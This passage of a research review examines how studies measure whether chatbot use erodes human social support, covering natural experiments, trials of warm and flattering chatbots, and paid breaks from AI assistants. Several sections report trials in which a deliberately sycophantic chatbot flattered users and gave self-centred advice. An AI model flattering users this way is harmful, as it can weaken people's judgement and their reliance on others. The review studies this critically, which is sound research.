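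De Freitas and colleagues measured perceived support in a separate survey of 101 Replika users. Respondents felt they could count on Replika more than on a close friend when things went wrong, but less than on a close relative. The team surveyed them only once. Asking the same questions before and after the update would have shown whether perceived support from people changed.

Research on model retirements has similar limits. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 27.2% of the forum's posts in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts about the backlash. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no published study had tested users' claims about what they had lost. All three papers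 examined posts or models, and none measured users' support, help-seeking or accountability.

### Why sudden loss differs from ordinary use

Distress after a loss doesn't show whether the lost thing was good or bad for someone's relationships. Divorce can be painful even for a person whose marriage had cut them off from their friends. When the companion app Soulmate closed, the researcher Jaime Banks heard from dozens of users, and Scientific American quotes her description of their "deep grief". That grief is evidence of attachment, but users could have felt it whether Soulmate had replaced their friends or helped them make new ones.

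How strongly users react may also depend on how the loss happens. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of an MIT Media Lab paper, reports that distress depends less on the technical change than on how users interpret it. Two companies could withdraw equally helpful chatbots and cause different amounts of distress because one explained its decision better.

Disruption can bias measures of human contact in either direction. If Marta's assistant disappeared, she might call her sister every night for two weeks to complain about it, then return to her old habits. A researcher who studied only those two weeks would wrongly conclude that the assistant had been displacing her sister. But the colleague she used to have lunch with may have found other company. If that friendship didn't revive, a researcher might conclude that the assistant had never displaced it.

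Following people for several months after they lose access to AI helps separate the disruption of losing it from longer-term effects, because the disruption should fade. But erosion can outlast the AI use that caused it, so a longer follow-up may still not reveal it. Choosing at random who gives up AI, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, makes the groups comparable but doesn't remove the disruption.

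### Age limits, national blocks and outages

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). In principle, researchers could compare changes among 17-year-olds with changes among 18-year-olds. But many people leave school or home at about 18, so the two groups' friendships might have changed differently even without the restriction.

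The restriction was also gradual. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Character.AI first limited daily chat time and gave teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources. The lists might explain any later increase in help-seeking. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a teenager who used the app for comfort "when I can't talk to my friends or therapist". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users who wanted stronger protection for minors but thought a total restriction was harmful to supportive uses. These accounts suggest what teenagers may have lost, but none measured whether support or help-seeking changed.

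Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 led to more formal studies, but they examine software developers' output. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compared Italy with France and Portugal, found an 8.7% fall in productivity immediately after the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though effects differed with experience. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a short-lived fall in output and concluded that users had got around the block. None of the three measured support, help-seeking or accountability.

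A block appears to have a smaller effect than it does when people get around it. If half of ChatGPT's users kept access through a virtual private network, the average change among all users would be half the change among those who lost access. People could also switch to another chatbot.

Outages are harder to anticipate and evade, but most last only hours. A few hours is too short for a friendship to recover, though it may be long enough to see whether people take questions to colleagues instead. None of these studies used an outage to test this.

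### Random offers

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly offer some people access to AI and leave everyone free to use it or not. The offer serves as an instrument, meaning something that changes AI use without affecting the outcome in any other way. The calculation corrects for people who ignore the offer:

effect of use = (difference in outcome between the groups) ÷ (difference in the share using AI)

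Suppose 30% of people offered a free subscription use an assistant, compared with 10% of those not offered one. A year later, average support from other people is 0.2 points lower in the offered group. The estimated effect of using the assistant is −0.2 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10), or −1 point. Comparing users with non-users could give a misleading estimate because lonelier people may be more likely to use AI.

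The calculation assumes that the offer affects support only through AI use. An advertisement that tells people they seem lonely might break this assumption by prompting them to phone a friend. The calculation also assumes that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from using AI, and that one person's offer doesn't affect another participant's support. The last assumption could fail if two friends are in the same study and one starts to see less of the other.

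The result applies only to people who use AI because of the offer. It gives little information about devoted users who would have paid for a companion anyway. The design also needs very large samples when the offer changes few people's use. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, a study would need about 3,100 people if the offer completely determined who used AI, but about 78,000 if it raised use by 20 percentage points. AI companies can reach that many people far more easily than universities can.

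### Staggered releases

Companies often release a feature to some users before others, which creates a temporary comparison group. If the company chooses the order at random, the release is an experiment. If it starts with paying customers or particular countries, researchers again have to assume parallel trends. They also need to know that people didn't change their behaviour in anticipation of the feature.

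Comparisons can also mislead when the effect grows over time. Suppose a feature causes its users to lose one weekly contact in the first month and another in the second. Group A gets it in January and group B in February. During February, both groups lose one contact, so comparing them wrongly suggests that the feature had no effect on group B. Standard regressions can produce this error because they use earlier recipients as a comparison group for later ones. Researchers can avoid it by comparing recipients only with people who don't yet have the feature.

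For either design, companies would have to share who received an offer or feature, when, why the company chose them, and how much everyone used the product, including people who declined or left. Researchers would also need dated records of model changes and outages, because an update halfway through a release could affect the groups differently. Usage logs don't cover users' contact with other people, so companies would also need to let researchers survey consenting users about the support they get from people, both before the change and for months afterwards. Independent researchers could link those answers to usage records without seeing any conversations.

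## Experiments that assign people to use AI

The studies in the previous section depended on a company or a regulator changing who could use AI. In a randomised trial, researchers make the change themselves. They might ask a randomly chosen half of their volunteers to talk to a chatbot every evening for a month and give the other half something else to do.

The result depends on what the comparison group does. Suppose 200 people talk to an assistant for ten minutes a night, and over a month their average score for support from other people falls from 20 to 19. If people with no task also fall to 19, the assistant did no harm compared with ordinary life. If people with a less flattering assistant stay at 20, the flattery lowered the score by one point. If people who text another volunteer rise to 21, using the assistant left people two points lower than texting a person did. A single trial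 could produce all three results, so a claim that AI erodes support is incomplete unless it names the comparison.

### Voice, text and topic

Most of the large trials compare one AI with another. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups that used ChatGPT for four weeks. Each group combined one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it. The trial accompanied the analysis of ChatGPT logs.

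*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned voice or topic, even though the conversations differed between groups. The first version of the paper had highlighted a fall in loneliness, especially among people assigned the engaging voice.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT changed anyone's social life. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Either change could have come from the chatbot, the time of year or regression to the mean. The trial would also find no difference between voice and text if both eroded support equally.

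### Why heavier use inside a trial proves little

The trial is better known for finding that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on it, whichever group they were in. These associations were small.

The experiment randomly assigned only whether participants typed or spoke to the AI and what they discussed. Participants chose how long to continue beyond the required five minutes a day, so any link between time spent and outcomes is correlational.

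Suppose half the participants have a quiet month, with friends away, and spend 8 minutes a day with the chatbot and 6 hours a week with other people. The other half have a busy month and spend 2 minutes a day with the chatbot and 10 hours a week with other people. The chatbot has no effect on anyone, yet the heavier users spend four hours a week less with other people, so comparing them with the lighter users would wrongly suggest that the chatbot reduces socialising. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this mistake. People assigned to type and people assigned to talk have about the same mix of quiet and busy months, so both groups average about 8 hours a week with other people.

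The researchers adjusted for people's initial scores, but that doesn't account for someone whose social life became quieter after the first survey. The bias could also make heavy use look better than it is, if talkative people spend more time with both friends and chatbots. Participants averaged only about five minutes of use a day, so chatting is unlikely to have directly replaced much of their social life.

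To measure how the amount of use affects people, researchers have to randomise the amount, for example by assigning some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty. They then need to compare everyone by assigned group, including those who ignored the instruction. People who skip their half-hour may be those with plans that evening, so leaving them out would again mix the effect of AI use with existing differences between people.

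### A warmer chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how strongly a chatbot acted like a friend to its users. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it produces a reply. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that makes replies friendlier when added to those numbers, with more humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and expressions of interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made replies colder, and adding half of it had a milder effect than adding all of it.

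A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. It randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the model, to discussing either personal matters or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

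The measure closest to a protective factor was a "social health" score based on the six-item Lubben scale and the eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. After adjustment for initial scores, people given a warm version of the chatbot scored 0.04 SD higher at the end of the month than people given a cold version (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), which is not a detectable difference. If a warm chatbot made people feel less lonely but also led them to lose friends, the two changes could cancel out in the combined score, so separate results for the two questionnaires would be more informative.

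Warmth changed how people felt about the chatbot. On 100-point scales, those with a warm version felt 10 points better understood and were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. That sadness grew over the month with every version, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, the warm versions' lead over cold ones in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4.

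Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. The classification depends only on whether each trend went up or down, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed and doesn't necessarily indicate addiction.

People assigned a warm version of the chatbot said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. This could erode their social support later if they act on it and see less of other people. But attachment to a chatbot isn't itself a loss of support, since someone could miss it badly and still call their sister every Sunday.

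### The goodbye test

Ratings of sadness are easy to exaggerate, so the team added a behavioural measure. At the end of the study, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers. They could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% chose to do it.

The test seems to capture real feeling, because people who said goodbye had rated their sadness at 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who didn't. But it also picks up politeness and curiosity. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm version but also fairly common with the coldest, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 16% of people felt more negative about it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

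To judge whether 44% is high, the researchers compared it with a separate study in which 1,506 people used the chatbot for a single session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of use as after one session. If 44% is the figure after a month, that implies about 28% after one session. Both studies recruited from the same pool of people but did not randomly assign them to one study or the other. People who sign up for 21 sessions may be more conscientious, or fonder of chatbots, than people who sign up for one.

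The same weakness affects the study's most surprising result about well-being. Within the month-long trial, people randomly assigned to discuss personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss policy (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Either discussing personal matters did harm or discussing policy did good. The researchers favour the second explanation because the policy group did better than the single-session participants (by 0.09 SD), while the personal group did about the same (0.01). Their explanation is plausible, but it depends on the comparison with single-session participants, which was not randomised. The interval they report for the 0.09 difference, 0.08 to 0.25, is also oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint.

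### Flattery, neutrality and no AI

The warmest setting the researchers tested scored 89% for sycophancy and the coldest 37%, so their trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* can separate them, because its flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they treated the user's views. Its 1,364 participants discussed matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which its researchers chose because the user might be making a mistake. Flattery probably matters less in requests such as help with a recipe.

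People with the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one. This is the trial's most direct sign of erosion, but satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, although a preregistered one. Only one of the four primary outcomes differed clearly between the groups. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to an AI, but the flattering AI weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The groups did not differ significantly in feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility or self-flattery.

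The measure compares Marta's preference for her sister with her preference for the AI, so the gap would narrow if she became more inclined to turn to the AI or less inclined to turn to her sister. Only a decline in her inclination to turn to her sister would be erosion of help-seeking from people. Rating each source separately, as in the General Help-Seeking Questionnaire, would distinguish the two changes.

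The researchers also estimate that 41% of the drop in satisfaction arose because the AI narrowed the gap between how understood users felt by it and by other people. This estimate has the same weakness as the finding about minutes of use, because the experiment randomized only who got a flattering AI, not how understood people felt. For example, someone whose family had a bad week could feel less understood by them and less satisfied with their company, whatever the AI said.

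The trial also had a group without AI, but the paper's main text reports no results for it. Comparing the AI groups with this group could in principle show whether flattery lowers satisfaction or neutral AI raises it. However, the researchers measured satisfaction weekly, and the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it had no matching satisfaction figure. Completion rates aren't directly comparable either, because 84% of the AI groups finished all 12 conversations, while 90% of the group without AI finished two surveys. The trial therefore shows that flattering AI did worse than neutral AI on satisfaction, but not that it did worse than no AI.

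"No AI" is also an imprecise label. The researchers gave that group no task between surveys, which is different from keeping people off AI. Members could presumably go on using ChatGPT, and the more of them who did, the closer the study would come to comparing extra AI use with ordinary use.

### One conversation, and the next one

Shorter experiments in the same paper suggest how flattery might affect relationships. In one, 592 people described a personal problem, named someone they would normally take it to, and discussed it with a flattering or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI expected that getting that person to understand them would take more effort (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD). Both effects were somewhat larger when that person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

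This experiment measured only expectations, because no participant went on to have the conversation. Marta might expect a call with her sister to be hard work, but find that her sister understands at once. Feeling that one has talked enough is also ambiguous, because the AI may have helped Marta settle a minor problem or kept her from telling anyone about a serious one.

A flattering chatbot could also influence people through its advice. In the three-week trial, the flattering AI's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other chatbots' advice, and users were more inclined to act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025), which the trial's paper cites, reports that users often take such advice without any gain in well-being, which is a different outcome from support. If people follow an assistant's advice, advice to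 cut off a friend could end a friendship without changing how much time they spend chatting with the assistant, and advice to apologize could save it.

### A fellow student or a journal

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend.

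Only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. Talking to Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did. But students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, so a trial that measured only mood would have made the chatbot look successful.

These results suggest that an evening with Sam is a missed opportunity for students who would otherwise have texted a classmate, but harmless and mildly pleasant for those who would have texted nobody. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says chatbots might be more valuable to isolated older people than to students surrounded by potential friends on campus.

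Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that students paired with a human met their partner briefly in person before they started texting, and that a third of the students swapped contact details at the end. Those students may have gained a source of support, which a loneliness score measures only indirectly. Most students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are.

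Neither account gives the size of the difference between the peer and chatbot groups. A clear fall in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differed.

Li suggests that people need to give care as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. This fits the argument that support depends on reciprocity. But the trial did not randomise who gave care, and the human partners differed from Sam in many other ways. Pairing some students with a peer who only listened would be a better test.

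### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano used a more neutral comparison task. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups typed alone on a device every day, so the comparison removes the effect of having a daily routine. It would also remove any other effect the tasks share, such as spending ten minutes less with family.

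Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. One question on the 18-item social health scale asks whether respondents would have the support they need from family or friends in a crisis. This question is excellent for research on protective factors because a chatbot can't easily count as family or friends. But the score averages the answer with others about things like spare time and creative expression, so a change in crisis support might not show up in the score.

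The Replika group did report a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49). By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The researchers interpret the higher ratings as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be a sign of stimulation. But the ratings could also mean that the Replika users felt more in need, or that some of them wanted these things from Replika. With five measures and up to four surveys, about one significant difference would also be likely by chance.

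People who saw Replika as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), and most of these effects were positive. But the experiment did not randomize how human-like people found it. The correlation also appeared, at 0.33, among people who played word games, some of whom credited the games with human qualities. Seeing a word game as human-like seems unlikely to improve relationships, so part of the link may come from people who tend to give high ratings to everything.

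Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept chatting, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that most people who try a companion chatbot at a researcher's request don't get hooked. The low rate of continued use also shows why the intentions in the warmth trial need checking against behaviour. The follow-up survey measured social health again, which could have revealed a lasting change, but the paper's follow-up results cover only continued use.

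### More AI than usual

The realistic alternative to extra AI use is now often ordinary AI use. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. For five weeks, 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. The researchers balanced the groups on gender, mental health conditions and earlier AI use.

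Perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the group with the daily task. The instructions probably produced some of this large increase, because one of the five suggested activities was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI. The groups also answered different questions, as people with the daily task rated their attachment to the assistant the researchers had given them, while the others rated their attachment to AI in general.

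Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants how much they liked spending time with other people, and report that this liking increased in the group with the daily task. Attachment to AI and interest in people can evidently rise together, at least over five weeks, which is a problem for using attachment as a proxy for AI displacing human contact. However, the question did not measure how much time participants actually spent with others.

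About a quarter of participants dropped out. Chandra and colleagues paid people after each part instead of offering a large bonus at the end. They thought this was fairer but accept that it probably made leaving easier. The group with the daily task had more than twice as much to do, so those who stayed in it may have been the people who enjoyed talking to AI.

### What a few weeks of paid use can show

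These trials are useful for comparing designs. A company can find out in three weeks whether a flattering model makes people less satisfied with their friends than a neutral model does. The trials are also useful for detecting changes that happen quickly, such as changes in whom people would ask for advice or how much effort they expect a conversation to take.

These experiments are much worse at detecting the loss of a friendship. Ten minutes a day for 21 days totals three and a half hours, and few friendships would lapse because of that. Few people will face serious trouble during the trial, so it provides little evidence about whether protective factors buffer people against such trouble.

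Assigned use also differs from chosen use. Most participants came from Prolific, and they chatted because researchers paid them to. In the Replika trial, people earned a bonus of up to $10 a week for chatting or playing every day, and they averaged 6.6 days out of seven. AI use could have a larger effect, good or bad, on someone who downloads a companion after a breakup and talks to it until three in the morning. The trials estimate the effect of ordinary volunteers using AI a little more, or using a different AI. Many heavy users would never join such a trial, and it would be unethical to assign anyone to three hours a night with a companion that might isolate them.

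Experiments also need enough participants who already had weak support to test whether AI affects them differently. In the flattery trial, the effects on the primary outcomes did not depend on the strength of people's social networks. That counts against the idea that only isolated people are affected, but testing for such a difference takes far more participants than testing for an average effect.

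### Reading a null result

"No significant effect" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with an effect large enough to matter. The confidence interval rules this out only if it excludes the smallest change that anyone would care about.

The margin of error is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The margin for the warmth trial below comes from the paper. The others are rough calculations from group sizes. They don't adjust for initial scores, and doing so would make the margins smaller.

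| Comparison | People per group | Margin of error (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold chatbot, social health | about 800 | ±0.06 |
| Flattering or neutral AI, time with others | about 340 | ±0.15 |
| Voice or text, loneliness | about 330 | ±0.15 |
| Chatbot or journal, loneliness | about 100 | ±0.28 |
| Replika or word games, social health | about 78 | ±0.32 |

In the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks, the size of the effect on social support was 0.10 SD. If researchers decide in advance that a change this large would matter, the warmth trial's interval, from −0.02 to 0.10, excludes a harmful effect of that size and almost excludes a beneficial one. This is evidence that a warm chatbot doesn't lower the support score more than a cold one does within a month.

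The flattery trial's result for time with others is much less conclusive. The estimate was −0.03 SD, with an interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.12, so flattery might have reduced or increased time with others by at least 0.10 SD, the amount that matters. The paper's conclusion that only people's perceptions changed is therefore stronger than the data allow. The Replika trial could have missed an effect of 0.30 SD.

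Even a narrow interval describes only the average effect. On a scale with an SD of 6 points, an average loss of 0.10 SD is 0.6 points. Everyone could lose 0.6 points, which nobody would notice, or one person in five could lose three points and the rest none.

An interval covers only the period of the trial. The warmth trial's interval allows a loss of at most 0.02 SD, which is trivial over four weeks. If the same loss recurred every four weeks, it would reach about 0.26 SD in a year. Nothing in the trial suggests that it would, and the chatbot's appeal was fading by the end. But a month of data can't show whether losses would accumulate over a year, however many people take part.

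## Experiments that take AI away from regular users

Researchers who assign people to use AI have trouble finding a comparison group that doesn't use it. People in the control group may keep using ChatGPT every day, and people who have never used an assistant are increasingly unusual. Researchers can avoid both problems with a deactivation experiment, where they recruit regular users and pay a randomly chosen group to stop for a while. This also lets them study use that people chose for themselves and may have kept up for years.

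### Paying people to leave Facebook

Most of the methods come from research on social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials run with Meta before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% for staying off it for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off it for the first week only. At the end, the six-week group scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested.

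Because the comparison group also takes a short break, everyone signs up for a study about quitting and then quits. The groups differ only in how long they stop and how much they earn. This makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expect, and should keep dropout rates similar between the groups.

The trials also tracked some participants' phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app but only 9 fewer on apps overall, because they spent most of the freed time on other apps. People who left Instagram gained no measurable time offline. An earlier study based on self-reports had suggested a larger shift to offline life. People who give up a technology don't necessarily spend the freed time with friends, so a trial has to measure how they use that time.

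Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had not run an experiment, by comparing users with each other and by following the same people over time. Both methods gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In November 2026, Dora Zhao and colleagues reported a similar trial of AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Zhao told Dolan (2026) that many experiments had already examined what happens when people start using AI, and that the team wanted to study sustained use (*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*).

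The researchers screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users on Prolific. Participants had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month, use it for at least 15 minutes a day, browse mainly in Chrome, and be willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of the 625 participants to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. They balanced the groups on how heavily and for how long people had used ChatGPT.

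A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, so it could detect ChatGPT use on a phone but not Claude use. The researchers therefore also asked participants whether they had used any assistant. Participants completed five surveys over three weeks and answered eleven daily prompts about their mood, their work, how many people they had interacted with and how long they had socialised.

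The table shows the difference between the two-week group and the one-day group, in SD units.

| Outcome | By the end of the break | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.099 | −0.164 |
| Social support | +0.104 | Not repeated |
| In-person interactions | +0.183 | Not repeated |
| Emotional state | No significant effect | +0.076, not significant |
| General well-being | No significant effect | +0.065, not significant |
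| Feeling competent | No significant effect | +0.181 |
| Feeling in control of one's life | No significant effect | +0.181 |

The effects are small. The trial measured support with the Lubben scale. If scores have an SD of 5, a rise of 0.104 SD would be about half a point, equivalent to half the participants moving up one answer band on one of the six questions. But the questions are about relatives and friends, so a rise is hard to explain by a change in how people felt about chatbots. Time spent socialising also rose, and the daily prompts recorded contact as it happened instead of relying on people's memory of the past fortnight.

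Support is the outcome closest to a protective factor, but the follow-up survey did not measure it, covering only AI use and the trial's main outcomes. The trial can't show whether the gain in support outlasted the break. Loneliness was still lower two weeks later, and the estimated effect was larger than at the end of the break. But the p-values imply confidence intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 at the end of the break and −0.30 to −0.03 at follow-up, so the true effect may not have grown.

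It is also unclear why the effect lasted. If AI displaces human contact from week to week, loneliness should have risen again as people returned to their assistants. Perhaps they kept up friendships they had revived, or used AI less than before. They reported using it less, but their ChatGPT records did not clearly confirm this.

There was no clear effect on mood, but the follow-up data were still compatible with an improvement of about 0.2 SD, more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook.

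The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.30 SD, three times the effect they found for loneliness. Small trials tend to overestimate the effects they detect. In this one, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant, so if the true effect on loneliness were 0.05 SD, any significant estimate would have been at least about 1.8 times that. Research on social media gives some reason to expect such overestimates. Seven earlier, smaller experiments on quitting social media found an average improvement in well-being of 0.11 SD, more than Allcott and colleagues found with a far larger sample.

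### Asking a person instead

Few participants were giving up an AI companion, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that the result may instead arise because people ask AI practical questions they would otherwise ask each other. In answers to an open-ended question, 7.7% described turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

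These people are unlikely to account for the whole result. They would each have had to become about 1.3 SD less lonely to produce an average fall of 0.10 SD on their own, which is a large change to expect from asking someone for a recipe. Others may have asked for help without mentioning it, since people answering an open question write only what comes to mind. Some participants also described paying more attention to the people around them, which needn't involve asking for help.

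A small study from South Korea suggests why people might stop asking each other questions. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users, most of them students, worked without language models for four days and wrote a diary entry when they wanted to use one. Participants assumed that others would find their questions tiring. One feared being seen as a "finger prince/princess", Korean slang for someone who asks others things that are easy to look up.

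The break still led participants to turn to other people, and two found them more helpful than AI. Another thought that people would discuss things more if the break lasted a year. With ten participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how common any of this is. It suggests, though, that AI could make asking someone a small question feel like an imposition, because the asker could have used a machine instead.

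In the larger trial, the break reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. The interaction between the break and account age was −0.109. If account age is in SD units, loneliness fell by about 0.21 SD among people whose accounts were one SD older than average and hardly at all among people whose accounts were one SD newer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over time.

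That would fit a gradual loss of human contact, but the researchers couldn't randomise when people had opened their accounts. Early adopters might be more likely to work alone at home, where a break from AI gives them more reason to contact someone. Daily time using AI made no difference to the effect (0.002). This is surprising if the break helps by freeing up time, though people estimate their own use so inaccurately that the study could have missed a real difference.

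### Who finished the trial

Dropout differed between the two groups, even though the one-day break should have kept it similar. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. A likely reason is that people in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, whereas those in the one-day group could earn only $5.71 for stopping.

This could make a useless break from AI look helpful. Suppose people with busy social lives tend to abandon surveys unless the pay is good. Most of them would stay in the better-paid two-week group and many would leave the one-day group, which would then look lonelier even if AI had no effect on anyone.

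Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, provides a way to calculate how bad this problem could be. The economist David Lee was studying a US job training programme, where researchers could compare wages only among people who had found work. The method estimates how many people appear in one group's results only because of the treatment, then assumes the worst about who they are. For the AI trial, their share of the two-week group's completers is:

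share to remove = (263/306 − 237/319) ÷ (263/306) ≈ 0.136

So about 36 of the 263 people who finished in the two-week group would probably have dropped out of the one-day group. Nobody knows which 36. Lee's method removes the 36 least lonely people and recalculates the effect, then puts them back and does the same with the 36 loneliest. If scores follow a normal curve, removing 13.6% of people from one end shifts the average of the rest by:

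φ(1.10) ÷ (1 − 0.136) = 0.218 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 0.25 SD

Here 1.10 is the point on the curve, in SDs from the average, beyond which 13.6% of people lie, and φ is the curve's height there. The shift is two and a half times the effect on loneliness. That effect could be anywhere from −0.35 to +0.15 SD, depending on which end of the curve is removed, even before allowing for chance.

Researchers can narrow this range by removing people separately at each starting level of loneliness. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, and the gap in dropout is the same at every level, the shift falls to about 0.18 SD. The range becomes −0.28 to +0.08, which still includes zero.

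The upper figure of +0.15 is an extreme scenario because it requires all 36 people to be less lonely than all of the other 227. The effect would disappear if the 36 were about 0.7 SD less lonely on average than the rest (0.10 ÷ 0.136), after allowing for how lonely they were at the start. That is possible, but the difference would be large.

Zhao and colleagues' main model used every survey that a person had answered, so people who left halfway through still contributed to the result. A second analysis gave extra weight to people who finished but resembled those who had left, and its results were similar in size and direction. These analyses make it less likely that differences recorded before people left explain the result, but they can't rule out unrecorded differences. For example, people may have left the one-day group because they had started going out every night.

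The difference in dropout between the groups matters more here than the total number of people who drop out. About 10% of participants dropped out of the Facebook trial, but completion rates in the two groups differed by only about two percentage points. Removing roughly 2% of people from one end of a distribution shifts its average by about 0.05 SD, and Allcott and colleagues found that the effect of leaving Facebook stayed above zero even in the worst case.

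Lee's method assumes that the longer break in the AI trial made some people more likely to finish and nobody less likely. But some users may have dropped out because two weeks without AI was too hard, and if so, even the worst-case range could be too narrow.

### People who broke the rules

Of the 263 people who finished in the two-week group, 214 (81%) avoided AI the whole time, as far as the researchers could tell. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps the other 49 in their randomly assigned group, so it estimates the effect of being asked and paid to stop using AI, whether or not people manage it. Leaving out the 49 would undo the randomisation, because nobody can identify the people in the one-day group who would also have failed to stop for two weeks.

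The effect among compliers, meaning people who stop if assigned to stop, comes from the same calculation as for random offers of AI:

effect among compliers ≈ −0.099 ÷ 0.81 ≈ −0.12 SD

This assumes that the break did nothing for people who broke the rules. But a single message to ChatGPT counted as a violation, so someone could use AI once in two weeks and still get most of the break's benefit. The effect of stopping completely is therefore probably between −0.10 and −0.12 SD. If more people used AI than the researchers detected, the effect could be larger.

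Allcott and colleagues avoided an all-or-nothing definition by measuring how much each person's use had fallen:

deactivation = 1 − (share of days the person used the platform ÷ comparison group's average share)

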